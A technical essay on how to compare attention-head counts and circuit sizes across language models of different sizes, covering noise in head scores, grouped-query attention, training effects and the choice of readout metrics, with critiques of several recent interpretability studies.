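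Varying the length of the list would settle this. Armstrong's appendix mentions tests with 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 heads, but the results give the share only for ten. Even fifty heads would be only 1% of the heads in the 72B model, a third of the fraction that ten heads make up in the smallest model.

Training also changes the share of the effect that ten heads carry, by as much as size does. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 784 heads both before and after instruction tuning, the share falls from 1.06 to 0.41 with tuning. In Mistral 7B it falls from 1.24 to 0.52. Two tuned versions of Qwen3 4B have shares of 0.69 and 1.24. When Armstrong replaced the system prompt in the version with 1.24, which asks for survey answers, with one for a helpful assistant, the same ten heads carried −0.70, so they pushed the second answer the opposite way. The largest models in the study are all instruction-tuned, and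 the only untuned ones have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. A plot that mixes tuned and untuned models will therefore exaggerate the effect of size.

Armstrong also uses a measure that does not involve counting heads, restoring the effect of the first answer in the residual stream at a single layer and measuring how much of the shift returns. Armstrong reports the same downward trend in this measure, from 0.91–1.21 in the untuned models to 0.13–0.72 in tuned models of 14B and above. But within the tuned Qwen2.5 models, the value does not fall steadily with size. It is 0.83 at 0.5B, 0.34 at 1.5B and 0.72 at 72B.

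### The largest of many noisy scores

Every measured score contains some noise, and the more heads a model has, the higher the largest score will be by luck alone. Suppose that none of a model's $n$ heads does anything for the task, and that their scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected value of the largest score is

$$E[M_n] = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

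where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below $x$. For head totals like those of Pythia 1B, Pythia 410M and a 70B model, it gives:

| Heads | Expected largest score | Expected number above 3 | Chance of at least one above 3 | Cut-off for a 5% chance of any false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.6 | 0.17 | 16% | 3.4 |
| 384 | 3.0 | 0.52 | 40% | 3.6 |
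| 5,120 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 4.3 |

As the number of heads grows, the largest score rises slowly, but the number of false positives above a fixed cut-off rises in proportion. With a cut-off of three standard deviations, a researcher would list about seven useless heads in the largest model and usually none in the smallest. This would look like a behaviour that has spread over many weak heads.

Real scores are neither independent nor normal, so it is better to measure the noise in each model than to assume it. Xu did this by scoring attention to a randomly chosen position instead of the correct one, 500 times per model, and taking the 99th percentile as the noise floor. Chance should put about 1% of heads above this floor, or about one head in Pythia 1B and four in Pythia 410M. In fact, 33 and 71 heads exceeded it, so chance accounts for few of them.

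However, Xu also says that a cut-off of 2 lies above the noise floor in every model and keeps 21–38% of heads, while only 4.7% of the heads in OLMo 1B are above the floor. Both can be true only if the two counts use different scores. This does not affect Xu's lists of induction heads, because the cut-off of 50 selects far fewer heads than the noise floor does. The danger is greater in studies that rank heads by small ablation effects.

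A head that ranks first partly by luck will also have an exaggerated score. Ranking heads on one set of prompts and measuring them on another, as Armstrong did, removes the exaggeration but leaves useless heads on the list, so a larger model's list of ten may still include more of them than a smaller model's.

### Removing a key-value head

In a model with grouped-query attention, setting the values of one key-value head to zero silences every query head in its group. (Setting the keys to zero does something else. All comparison scores become equal, so the query heads spread their attention evenly and continue to write to the residual stream.)

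Suppose three query heads in Qwen2.5 7B carry a behaviour. If all three share one key-value head, removing that head stops the behaviour, and the result is 1 of 112 key-value heads. If each uses a different key-value head, stopping the behaviour takes three removals, and the result is 3 of 112. Counted as query heads, the result is 3 of 784 in both cases. The removals also disable query heads that don't carry the behaviour, four in the first case and 18 in the second, and any damage from losing these will look like part of the behaviour.

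The size of the unit removed also matters when only one of the models shares keys and values. One head is 0.26% of the heads in Pythia 410M, while one key-value head in Qwen2.5 7B controls 0.89% of the query heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, removing one key-value head disables eight query heads. A model with larger units will tend to need fewer removals for the same damage, which matters for any claim, such as Venkatesh's, that grouped-query models have more concentrated circuits.

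Query heads are the safer unit for such comparisons because both kinds of model have them and a researcher can set one query head's output to zero without changing the other heads in its group. If a study is about the shared keys and values themselves, removing another key-value head in the same layer is a suitable control because it disables the same number of query heads.

### Induction heads in Xu's models

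Xu's counts show how much these corrections can change a comparison. Xu counted the heads that pass the attention test for induction at a cut-off of 50, and the shares are calculated from those counts.

| Model | Head dimension | Total heads | Induction heads | Share | At other cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 124M | 64 | 144 | 5 or 6 | 3.5% or 4.2% | Summary gives 3–6 |
| Pythia 410M | 64 | 384 | 11 | 2.9% | 8 at 100 |
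| Pythia 1B | 256 | 128 | 3 | 2.3% | 6 at 30, 11 at 10 |
| OLMo 1B | 128 | 256 | 3 | 1.2% | 2 at 100 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 128 | 256 | 4 | 1.6% | 4 at 30, 3 at 100 |

For the 124M model, Xu names five heads at this cut-off in one passage and gives their number as six in another.

Pythia 410M has 11 induction heads and Pythia 1B has 3, but these are nearly equal as fractions of each model's heads. If the shares were exactly equal, the 14 heads would divide into 10.5 and 3.5. The total width of the induction heads is also similar, at 704 dimensions in Pythia 410M (11 × 64) and 768 in Pythia 1B (3 × 256). At the looser cut-offs of 30 and 10, Pythia 1B's share rises to 4.7% and 8.6%. A researcher who chose a looser cut-off for Pythia 1B could report that it uses up to three times as large a share of its heads for induction as the smaller model. The difference in counts gives no reason to think that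 the two models have different mechanisms, though none of this shows that they have the same one.

Xu describes the size of the induction circuit as sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of heads. The evidence for this claim is limited. The models' parameter counts vary widely, but their head totals span only a threefold range, from 128 to 384, and the model with the most heads also has the most induction heads.

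Comparing Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B is a better test of division. Both have 16 layers and a width of 2,048, but OLMo has 16 heads per layer to Pythia's 8, and OLMo's heads are half as large. If OLMo divided the same work among smaller heads, it should have about six induction heads. Xu found three, and two of them accounted for nearly all the damage. This is only weak evidence against simple division, because the two models also differ in training data and other design details, and OLMo answered only 20 of the 2,000 test prompts correctly to begin with.

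### Models trained with different numbers of heads

The cases so far divide the same computation into different numbers of heads. But the number of heads may also affect what a model learns, in which case correcting for head count would hide a real difference. Several groups have varied the number of heads on purpose.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In the first, which they call a linear map, the model is given 16 random bits and must produce 16 more, each of which depends on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd. Finding those three positions is the hard part. When they biased the attention towards the right positions, the model learned almost at once. In the second task, rows of coloured cells change according to one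 of many rules, and the model must infer the rule from earlier rows.

One experiment fixed the width at 128 and varied the number of heads from 1 to 128, so the head dimension fell from 128 to 1. On the linear map, the model with 128 one-dimensional heads still learned quickly. On the cellular task, it learned much more slowly than models with fewer, larger heads, probably because such small heads could not store enough information about the rule. A separate test kept the head dimension at 4, 8 or 16 and added heads, which also widened the model. More heads led to a lower final loss on both tasks.

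Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so a model with more heads has more chances to find one. This would be a real effect of head count on learning, but it remains a hypothesis because their experiments measured loss, not how many heads the trained models used. The experiments did reveal one case, in a one-layer model with eight heads, where a sudden fall in loss coincided with two heads jointly learning the positions for a single output bit.

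Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance–Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers*, approached the same choice through theory. They studied a one-layer model that has to combine information from several earlier tokens, and proved an upper bound on its error. In that bound, each earlier position $m$ that the model reads contributes an amount proportional to

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{d_m}{d}}+\frac{1.3\,e^{0.02m}}{H_m},$$

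where $d$ is the length of a token's vector, $H_m$ is the number of heads assigned to that position and $d_m$ is their dimension. (The square root disappears once $d_m$ reaches $d$.) Larger heads lose less of each token, and more heads pick out the position more accurately, but a fixed width does not allow both.

The example is a model of width 256 that must add up the last four tokens, each a vector of 8 numbers. The bound is lowest with 32 heads of 8 dimensions, eight heads for each token, and trained models also had the lowest error at this setting. In this solution, eight heads share what most people would call one job, such as fetching the token two places back, so dividing a job can be the best use of a fixed width. But the groups of eight come from the mathematical construction, and low error in a trained model does not prove that its heads form the same groups.

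Yu and colleagues also found a trade-off between the number and size of heads in small models trained on Shakespeare. They advise starting with few heads, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found that many small heads did best on their tasks. Both groups found that heads can become too small, though the size at which this happens depends on the task.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) come closest to showing a change in mechanism with an experiment in *Beyond Induction Heads*. They trained a two-layer model on pairs of items and labels. An item's label depended on which of three tasks applied, so the model had to infer the task from four examples before it could label a new item. Their basic model learned this in three jumps. It first used only the new item, with 30–40% accuracy. It then also used the labels in the examples, which raised accuracy to about 75%, and finally combined each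 item with its label and reached 100%. The attention patterns changed at each jump.

With several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, and different heads could develop different circuits in parallel. Minegishi and colleagues still saw abrupt changes when they measured the circuits directly. In their models, the number of heads affected both the internal organisation and the order in which the parts developed, so a difference between two models with different head counts may be real even though the architecture caused it.

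How much of this carries over to language models is unclear. Most of these experiments used one to four layers and a single task, so spare heads had no other task to learn. The patterns that Baherwani and colleagues studied depend on fixed positions, and they warn that patterns that depend on context, such as induction, may behave differently. They also studied Pythia models from 14M to 410M parameters and found that abilities appeared when several heads learned useful attention patterns, but those models differ in more than their number of heads. The toy results are good evidence that head count can affect learning, but they don't show how to convert 11 heads in one model into an equivalent number in another.

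### Heads with several jobs

In a language model, each head also has to serve a great variety of text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a tool for inspecting heads and use it on Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from Anthropic. Earlier work had identified one head in an early layer as part of the mechanism that tracks the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text it turned out to do three unrelated things:

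- From a newline, it attends to the previous newline, which is the behaviour already known.
- When the tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", it attends from the second part to the first.
- When the tokenizer splits a long word such as "interpretability", it attends from the later part to the earlier part.

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the behaviours are distinct, though they treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses, not a test. Another head, known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, showed no such clusters. Their best guess is that this head has one general job, helping the model repeat relevant content from earlier in the text.

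If two models must do the same number of tasks and one has a third as many heads, each of its heads must do three times as many tasks on average, unless heads in the other model share some tasks. *HeadVis* does not test this, because it does not vary the number of heads. But the possibility affects how to interpret a short list of heads. Three heads out of 128 may each perform induction among other tasks, while eleven out of 384 may be more specialised. Removing the three would then harm predictions on unrelated text more than removing the eleven.

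Xu's results support this only in part. The three heads that join the Pythia 1B list when the cut-off drops from 50 to 30 probably have two roles, induction and attending to the first token of the text, which many heads do by default. But Pythia 410M, which has three times as many heads, also has a head like this. Its attention to the first token is 287 times the baseline, its induction score is 124, and removing it alone halves the model's accuracy on the induction test. Heads can evidently have several roles even in a model with many heads. To check whether the listed heads have other roles, a researcher can remove them and compare the loss on ordinary text with the loss on the task.

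### Making the comparison

The simplest correction is to report each head count as a fraction of the model's total heads, along with the head dimension. All heads within one of these models have the same size, so the fraction of heads is also the fraction of the model's total head dimensions. This corrects for differences in the total number of heads and, when the readout is attention, for the same work being split evenly among more heads. It does not correct for noise, and when the readout is based on effect, heads that split the work can still fall below the cut-off.

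A curve avoids the cut-off. The researcher removes heads in order of their scores, a few at a time, and plots the remaining performance against the share of heads removed. Xu's figures give a few points on such curves:

| Model | Heads removed | Share removed | Accuracy left, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 3 | 0.8% | 23% |
| Pythia 410M | 8 | 2.1% | 3% |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 2.9% | 0% |
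| Pythia 1B | 3 | 2.3% | 6% |
| Pythia 1B | 6 | 4.7% | 1% |
| Pythia 1B | 11 | 8.6% | 0% |

Xu chose the set of three heads in Pythia 410M by a different method from the others. Pythia 1B is the more concentrated model by number of heads, since removing three eliminates 94% of its accuracy. Measured by share of heads, the two models are about equal, because almost no accuracy is left after removing 2.1% of the heads in one and 2.3% in the other. After those removals, one model gives two correct answers and the other gives five, far too few to support a conclusion about the difference.

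The removals on such a curve should be cumulative, because the effects of single heads do not add up. Each point also needs a control that removes randomly chosen heads from the same layers, with more than one draw. In Pythia 1B, Xu removed eleven random heads and saw accuracy rise from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%, and Xu could find no consistent reason. In OLMo 1B, by contrast, all the draws ended between 0.75% and 1.95%. Even a single draw can weaken a claim. In OLMoE, removing four random heads cut accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%, so most of the damage from removing the four induction heads may not be specific to them.

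The strongest correction is to compare models that match on the property in question. Pythia 410M and 1.4B have the same number of heads, so ten heads are the same share of each model, and noise has the same number of chances to produce a high score. The two models still differ in head dimension, so division remains a possible explanation.

Some Qwen3 models are matched even more closely, because their designers did not tie the width to the number of heads. Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B both have 28 layers with 16 query heads and 8 key-value heads each, and Qwen3 4B and 8B both have 36 layers with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads each. The head dimension is 128 in all four models. The models in each pair differ mainly in the width of the residual stream and the size of the feed-forward parts.

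Armstrong tested all four models and found that the share of the effect carried by ten heads fell from 1.06 to 0.61 between 0.6B and 1.7B, and from 0.69 to 0.48 between 4B and 8B. The fixed list length cannot explain either fall, so at least part of Armstrong's trend probably reflects how the models work. The 0.6B model is a poor baseline because its first answer shifts the probability of "Yes" by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.09 in the 1.7B model. The fall from 4B to 8B is better evidence, but it is smaller than the gap between the two tuned versions of the 4B model. In Qwen2.5, where the 0.5B and 1.5B models have equal numbers of query heads, the share rises with size.

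A clean test of how dividing the same width among more or fewer heads affects a model would need two models with the same width and depth but different numbers of heads. No two released Pythia models meet this condition. Someone would have to train such a pair on ordinary text and compare the roles of the heads as well as the loss.

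## Choosing the readout

The choice of readout, the quantity used to score heads, can make two models appear to differ even when they have the same width and head count. Some readouts describe where a head attends, others describe what it writes, and the rest measure how the model's answer changes after an intervention. These often give different results for the same head. Several also shrink towards zero when a model is confident, which distorts the comparison whenever the task is easier for one of the two models.

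### The formulas

For a prompt with a correct answer $c$ and a chosen wrong answer $w$, let $z_k$ be the logit, or raw score, that the model gives to token $k$. The model converts logits into probabilities with

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

| Readout | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to a target | $A_{ij}$, from position $i$ to target $j$ | What the head writes |
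| Direct contribution | $(u_c-u_w)^\top W_O r_i$ | Effects that pass through later layers |
| Logit difference | $z_c - z_w$ | All other tokens |
| Probability | $p_c$ | Changes near 0 and near 1 |
| Log-probability | $\ln p_c$ | Changes near certainty |
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which $z_c$ is the highest logit | Changes that leave the top token in place |
| KL divergence | $\sum_k p_k \ln (p_k/q_k)$ | Whether the change helped or hurt |

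In the second row, $r_i$ is the head's result vector, $W_O$ is its block of the output projection, and $u_c$ and $u_w$ are the two answers' rows in the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. The first two readouts need only an ordinary run of the model. For the next four, the researcher measures the quantity before and after an intervention and takes the difference. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the two runs directly, where $q$ stands for the probabilities after the intervention.

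An attention score depends on which position counts as the target. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* defines its induction score as attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token. The scores stay low even on an induction task, because an induction head attends to the position right after that occurrence. Using that position as the target instead changes the label of about 13% of heads.

The logit difference equals the log odds between the two answers, $z_c - z_w = \ln(p_c/p_w)$, because the softmax denominator cancels. An increase of 1 therefore multiplies those odds by about 2.7 in any model.

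To measure accuracy, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) counts an answer as right if it outranks a short list of alternatives, while other studies require it to outrank every token in the vocabulary. A model that tends to continue with a function word such as "the" can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

### The same effect in a small and a large model

When a prompt has only two possible answers, the probability of the correct one depends only on the logit difference $D$, as $p_c = 1/(1+e^{-D})$. In this example, removing a certain head lowers $D$ by 2 in both a small model and a large one. The last column adds a model that gets the prompt wrong even before the head is removed.

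| Readout | Small model, $D$ from 1 to −1 | Large model, $D$ from 6 to 4 | Failing model, $D$ from −4 to −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fall in probability | 0.46 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Fall in log-probability | 1.0 | 0.016 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy | Right, then wrong | Right both times | Wrong both times |
| KL divergence | 0.46 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Fall as a share of the starting $D$ | 200% | 33% | −50% |

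The head has the same effect on the logit difference in all three models. Its effect on probability is 30 times as large in the small model as in the large one, and its effect on log-probability is 64 times as large. A plot of the fall in probability against model size would show the head's effect getting smaller, although the head changes the odds by the same factor in all three models.

The slopes explain the pattern:

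$$\frac{dp_c}{dD} = p_c(1-p_c), \qquad \frac{d\ln p_c}{dD} = 1-p_c.$$

At $D = 6$, the slopes of probability and log-probability are both about 0.0025, so almost any change in $D$ barely affects either readout. As $p_c$ approaches zero, probability flattens again, but log-probability keeps falling almost one for one with $D$.

Accuracy on one prompt is a step function of $D$, with the step at $D = 0$. Averaging over many prompts makes it smoother, but how much it changes still depends mainly on how many prompts start close to the step. That number may differ between the two models even if the head does exactly the same thing in both. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of interventions on single directions in activation space, reports both the fractional fall in logit difference and the share of answers that flip. It treats the first as the better guide to whether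 an intervention worked.

The numbers in the table are all correct, and the choice of readout depends on the question. The large model can answer this prompt without the head, and accuracy is the right measure for a researcher who wants to know whether the behaviour would survive the head's removal. To find out whether the head does the same job in both models, a researcher should look at the logit difference. A simple safeguard here is to compare the models on prompts where they start from similar logit differences, or to plot the fall in logit difference on each prompt against its starting value.

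### Why probability misses harmful heads

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made the first systematic comparison of these metrics for activation patching, which copies activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Their effects start from a corrupted prompt, and they normalise the logit difference as

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

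so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name in the name task. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by changing the repeated name, which left the original answer with an average probability of 0.03. Copying one of these heads back in could lower that probability by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, so a negative effect had to be −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so they missed it using probability, but they detected it using either logit difference or KL divergence. With a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the probability started at 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability.

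The choice of readout also changed where an effect appeared to be. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward blocks on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. This agrees with Mahale's finding that the metric matters most for location.

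They recommend logit difference partly because it cancels effects that the two answers share. A head that raises the score of every name equally helps the model produce a name but doesn't help it choose between Mary and John, so the logit difference stays the same. Their largest model has 6 billion parameters, but the argument about the floor is arithmetic and holds at any size.

### Attention to the answer and effect on the answer

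Attention is the readout that takes the least compute, and many head counts are based on it. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu tested how well attention predicts causal effects on four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward parameters for each token. All three models use about 1 billion parameters per token, so the study compares model families rather than sizes.

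For the name task, Xu picked heads with four attention tests, which the paper calls screens:

- **Previous-token:** attention to the preceding token is at least 100 times the baseline.
- **Induction:** the head passes Xu's induction test at the usual cut-off of 50 times the baseline.
- **Name-mover:** the five heads that, from the last position, attend most to the correct name relative to the repeated name.
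- **S-inhibition:** the five heads that attend most to the repeated name, with at least twice as much attention there as on the correct name.

Xu then replaced the outputs of each group with their averages and measured accuracy over the full vocabulary on 500 prompts. For the last two groups, the table also gives the mean and standard deviation for ten random groups of the same size from the same layers. Changes are in percentage points.

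| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Logit difference before | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Previous-token heads removed | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads removed | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover heads removed | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random controls | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| S-inhibition heads removed | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random controls | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

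Each model depends most on a different group of heads. In Pythia 1B, the strongest name-mover candidate attends to the correct name about 20 times as much as to the repeated one, a far higher ratio than for any head in the other two models. Yet removing it and the next four candidates does not make the model's answers worse. Xu calls such heads correlates, because they show the expected attention pattern but the answer does not depend on them. According to Xu, they attend to the correct name because earlier layers have already computed the answer.

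In the same model, however, removing the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together cut accuracy by 53 points, to 37.6%, and took the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. Removing the S-inhibition heads alone cut accuracy by 33 points. So the name-mover heads do matter once the S-inhibition heads are missing, and removing a group by itself can hide its role.

The study needs replication because one of its baselines is odd. It reports that GPT-2 with 124 million parameters preferred the correct name on only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3% for GPT-2 small. The two studies must have used different models or set-ups that differ in some important way.

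### When accuracy stays the same and the margin falls

In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point but lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The typical odds in favour of the correct name fell from about 52:1 to 2.6:1. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have concluded that these heads were irrelevant.

Xu concludes that OLMoE has one component that determines the winner and another that sets the margin, but a simpler explanation is possible. Accuracy compares the correct name with every token in the vocabulary, and on about 41% of prompts OLMoE ranks some other word, such as a function word, above both names. S-inhibition heads are supposed to lower the repeated name's logit. If removing them raises that logit and leaves the correct name where it was relative to the other tokens, the logit difference falls and accuracy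 stays the same. Reporting the two names' logits separately would show whether this happened.

The paper reports that the correct name stays on top for nearly every prompt, but it was on top for only 58.6% of prompts to begin with. The table of random controls covers only accuracy, so readers cannot tell how much ten random groups would have lowered the logit difference.

The greater-than task is a second example, and it shows the ceiling from the worked example in real models. Xu selected the five heads in each model that attended most to the digits of the starting year. All three models began with 99.6% accuracy. Removing these heads lowered the logit difference by 1.98 in OLMo 1B and by 2.33 in OLMoE. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points in OLMo 1B and by 4.6 points in OLMoE.

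The next table shows which group of heads lowered accuracy most on each task. For the sequence task ("Monday, Tuesday, ..."), the special group attends from the last token to itself. The binding task uses prompts such as "Ann lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Ann lives in", and its special group attends to the correct city.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name-mover, −18 |
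| Greater-than | Starting-year, −69 | No group reaches −1 | Previous-token, −6 |
| Next in sequence | Self-attending, −38 | Self-attending, −81 (random −58) | Previous-token, −58 |
| Binding | City heads after filtering, −16 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

Xu proposes, based on the last column, that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for such tasks. One of the three supporting cases, the greater-than task in OLMoE, depends on the readout. Removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy more than removing the starting-year heads did (6.0 points against 4.6), but it lowered the logit difference slightly less (2.21 against 2.33). Since Xu argues in the same paper that accuracy is the wrong main metric for ablation studies, this case is weak support for the hypothesis.

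In Pythia 1B, the first version of the binding test picked five heads whose removal raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of them mainly attend to the first token of the prompt and were selected because of their secondary attention to the city. The table shows the group selected after excluding such heads. The same filter failed in OLMo 1B, where heads that mainly attend to the first token also do the binding. When Xu removed the original heads one at a time, accuracy rose for all five in Pythia 1B. In OLMo 1B, it fell for three, rose for one and barely changed for the fifth.

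Ratios of attention can also mislead by being high for a position that receives little attention. Pythia 1B's top candidate head on the sequence task puts 91% of its attention on the previous token and 7% on the current one. Its self-attention still scored 9.5 times the baseline because the head gives almost nothing to the remaining positions.

### Limits of the logit difference

The size of a logit difference depends on how confident the model is overall. If one model's logits were all twice another's, both models would rank tokens in the same order, but every head in the first would have twice the effect on the logit difference. The larger effects would reflect a real difference in confidence, though each head would have the same role in both models.

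Dividing by the baseline removes a common factor like this but exaggerates effects when the baseline is small. Pythia 1B's baseline logit difference on the binding task is only 0.39. Removing the harmful heads raised it by 1.04, which is 267% of the baseline. The same increase would be 68% of OLMo 1B's baseline of 1.54, so a table of normalised effects would make Pythia's heads look about four times as powerful.

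*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) divides by the gap between two prompts instead. Its main model, Gemma 2 9B, sees worked additions in which every sum is one too high, and should continue in the same way. With $F$ for the logit of the ordinary sum minus the logit of the raised one, the effect of replacing a head's activity is

$$r = \frac{F_{\text{changed}}(\text{raised sums}) - F(\text{raised sums})}{F(\text{raised sums}) - F(\text{ordinary sums})}.$$

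A value of −1 means the model has gone back to ordinary addition. The denominator is large whenever the two kinds of prompt lead to clearly different answers, even if the model is nearly undecided on one of them. It is still small for a weak model. For example, if swapping the names in a prompt changes the logit difference from 0.39 to −0.39, the denominator is only 0.78.

A difference can also change because of the term researchers overlook. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the improvement in prediction between an early and a late token of a text. Removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning, because the damaged models had become worse at ordinary prediction and context could improve their predictions more. Similarly, a logit difference may shrink because the correct answer's logit fell or because the wrong answer's logit rose.

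Studies also use "logit difference" for different quantities. On the greater-than task, Xu subtracts the average logit of the invalid years from the average logit of the valid ones. This is not the log-odds of a valid answer, and a change of 2 in it is not equivalent to a change of 2 on the name task.

### What a head writes

Direct contribution measures the head's output and, like attention, needs no intervention. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses it to find heads that retrieve a fact from a long text. The tests hide a sentence, the needle, among thousands of irrelevant tokens. The model copies its answer from the needle in literal retrieval, but must infer it from the needle's meaning in non-literal retrieval, where the question and the needle may share no words. A head may then attend to "Eiffel Tower" while its output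 contributes to the logit for the name "Yuki".

An older score from Wu and colleagues gives a head credit only if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the token the model produces. The top head averages 0.97 on this score in literal retrieval and 0.03 in non-literal retrieval. The score drops because, by definition, a head that attends to one word and writes another can never get credit. A researcher who tested a small model on literal prompts and a large one on non-literal prompts could wrongly report that retrieval heads disappear in larger models.

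Gema and colleagues call their own score LOCOS. For each position $j$ it calculates

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\,u_c^\top W_O v_j,$$

the head's attention to that position multiplied by how far the value it copies from there raises the answer's logit. They add up $\phi_j$ over the needle and subtract the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the other text. Query heads that share keys and values still receive separate scores.

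They then disabled the top heads by replacing their queries with averages, which makes their attention nearly independent of content. Performance is ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap between the model's answer and the correct one that runs from 0 to 1. For Qwen3 8B, which has 1,152 query heads, the results with 50 heads disabled were:

| How the heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None disabled | 0.401 |
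| Wu's score on non-literal prompts | 0.337 |
| Wu's score on literal prompts | 0.292 |
| Needle minus other text, attention only | 0.148 |
| Needle minus other text, LOCOS | 0.000 |

With random heads, the score was between 0.358 and 0.402. About half of the improvement over Wu's score came from contrasting the needle with the rest of the text, a comparison that uses only attention. The other half came from including the head's output, whose contribution may be underestimated because ROUGE-L cannot go below zero.

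Of the six models tested, Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3.1 32B showed no advantage for LOCOS over the attention-only version, and Gemma 3 27B showed the reverse. Disabling 20 heads in Gemma 3 27B lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118 when the attention-only version chose them, but only to 0.369 when LOCOS did. Disabling 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3 32B lowered the score to 0.077, a smaller effect than in Qwen3 8B. But 50 heads are 1.2% of the heads in Qwen3 32B and 4.3% of those in Qwen3 8B, so the smaller effect is not evidence that retrieval is spread across more heads in larger models.

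It can be circular to choose heads because they raise the answer's logit and then show that the answer suffers without them. To address this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which had little effect. They describe these as heads that support the answer from outside the needle. But a head also gets a negative score if it reads the needle and writes against the answer, and there is no reason to expect that removing such a head would do harm. The controls on other tasks are more reassuring, since factual recall and arithmetic stayed near their normal levels when the top LOCOS heads were disabled.

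Direct contribution also leaves out everything that happens between the head and the output. Later heads may amplify or cancel what the head wrote, and later feed-forward blocks may make it useful even if it did not point towards the answer at first. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, only 2 of the top 10 in Qwen3 8B and 3 of the top 10 in Gemma 3 12B were also in the LOCOS top 10. This overlap is far above chance but far too small to treat the two lists as interchangeable. LOCOS also picked several heads in the first layer of Gemma 3 12B that patching did not, and it is unclear from the evidence which ranking is right about them. A deeper model has more layers after a typical head, so direct contribution may leave out more of that head's effect.

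### Heads chosen by similarity in 17 models

Some studies choose heads because their activity resembles a target pattern. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested whether this resemblance indicates a causal role in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete sequences of words with patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B.

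They ranked every head in three ways. The first ranking used how closely a head's outputs across eight such patterns matched human brain recordings for the same patterns. The second used how consistently a head's outputs grouped items by pattern, regardless of language or answer format. The third, a causal ranking, used attribution patching to estimate how much a head's activity would restore the probability of the correct answer on a scrambled prompt. They then set heads to zero in the order of each ranking and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random heads.

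| Ranking | Largest average loss beyond random | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Causal estimate | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Grouping by pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain recordings | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Within models, the correlation between brain similarity and causal estimate averaged 0.017. A head can represent the task recognisably even when the model doesn't depend much on that head.

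One group of heads in this study, the "novelty" heads, resembles Xu's correlates. They attend to the symbol that appears only once, which is also the correct answer in five of the eight patterns. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. Pinier and colleagues did not match the random groups by layer, which could explain part of the gap, and they acknowledge the need for layer-matched controls. Xu found that removing any five heads from the first layer of OLMo 1B lowered the score on the sequence task by an average of 57.5 points, so removing a random group that includes early heads may be unusually damaging.

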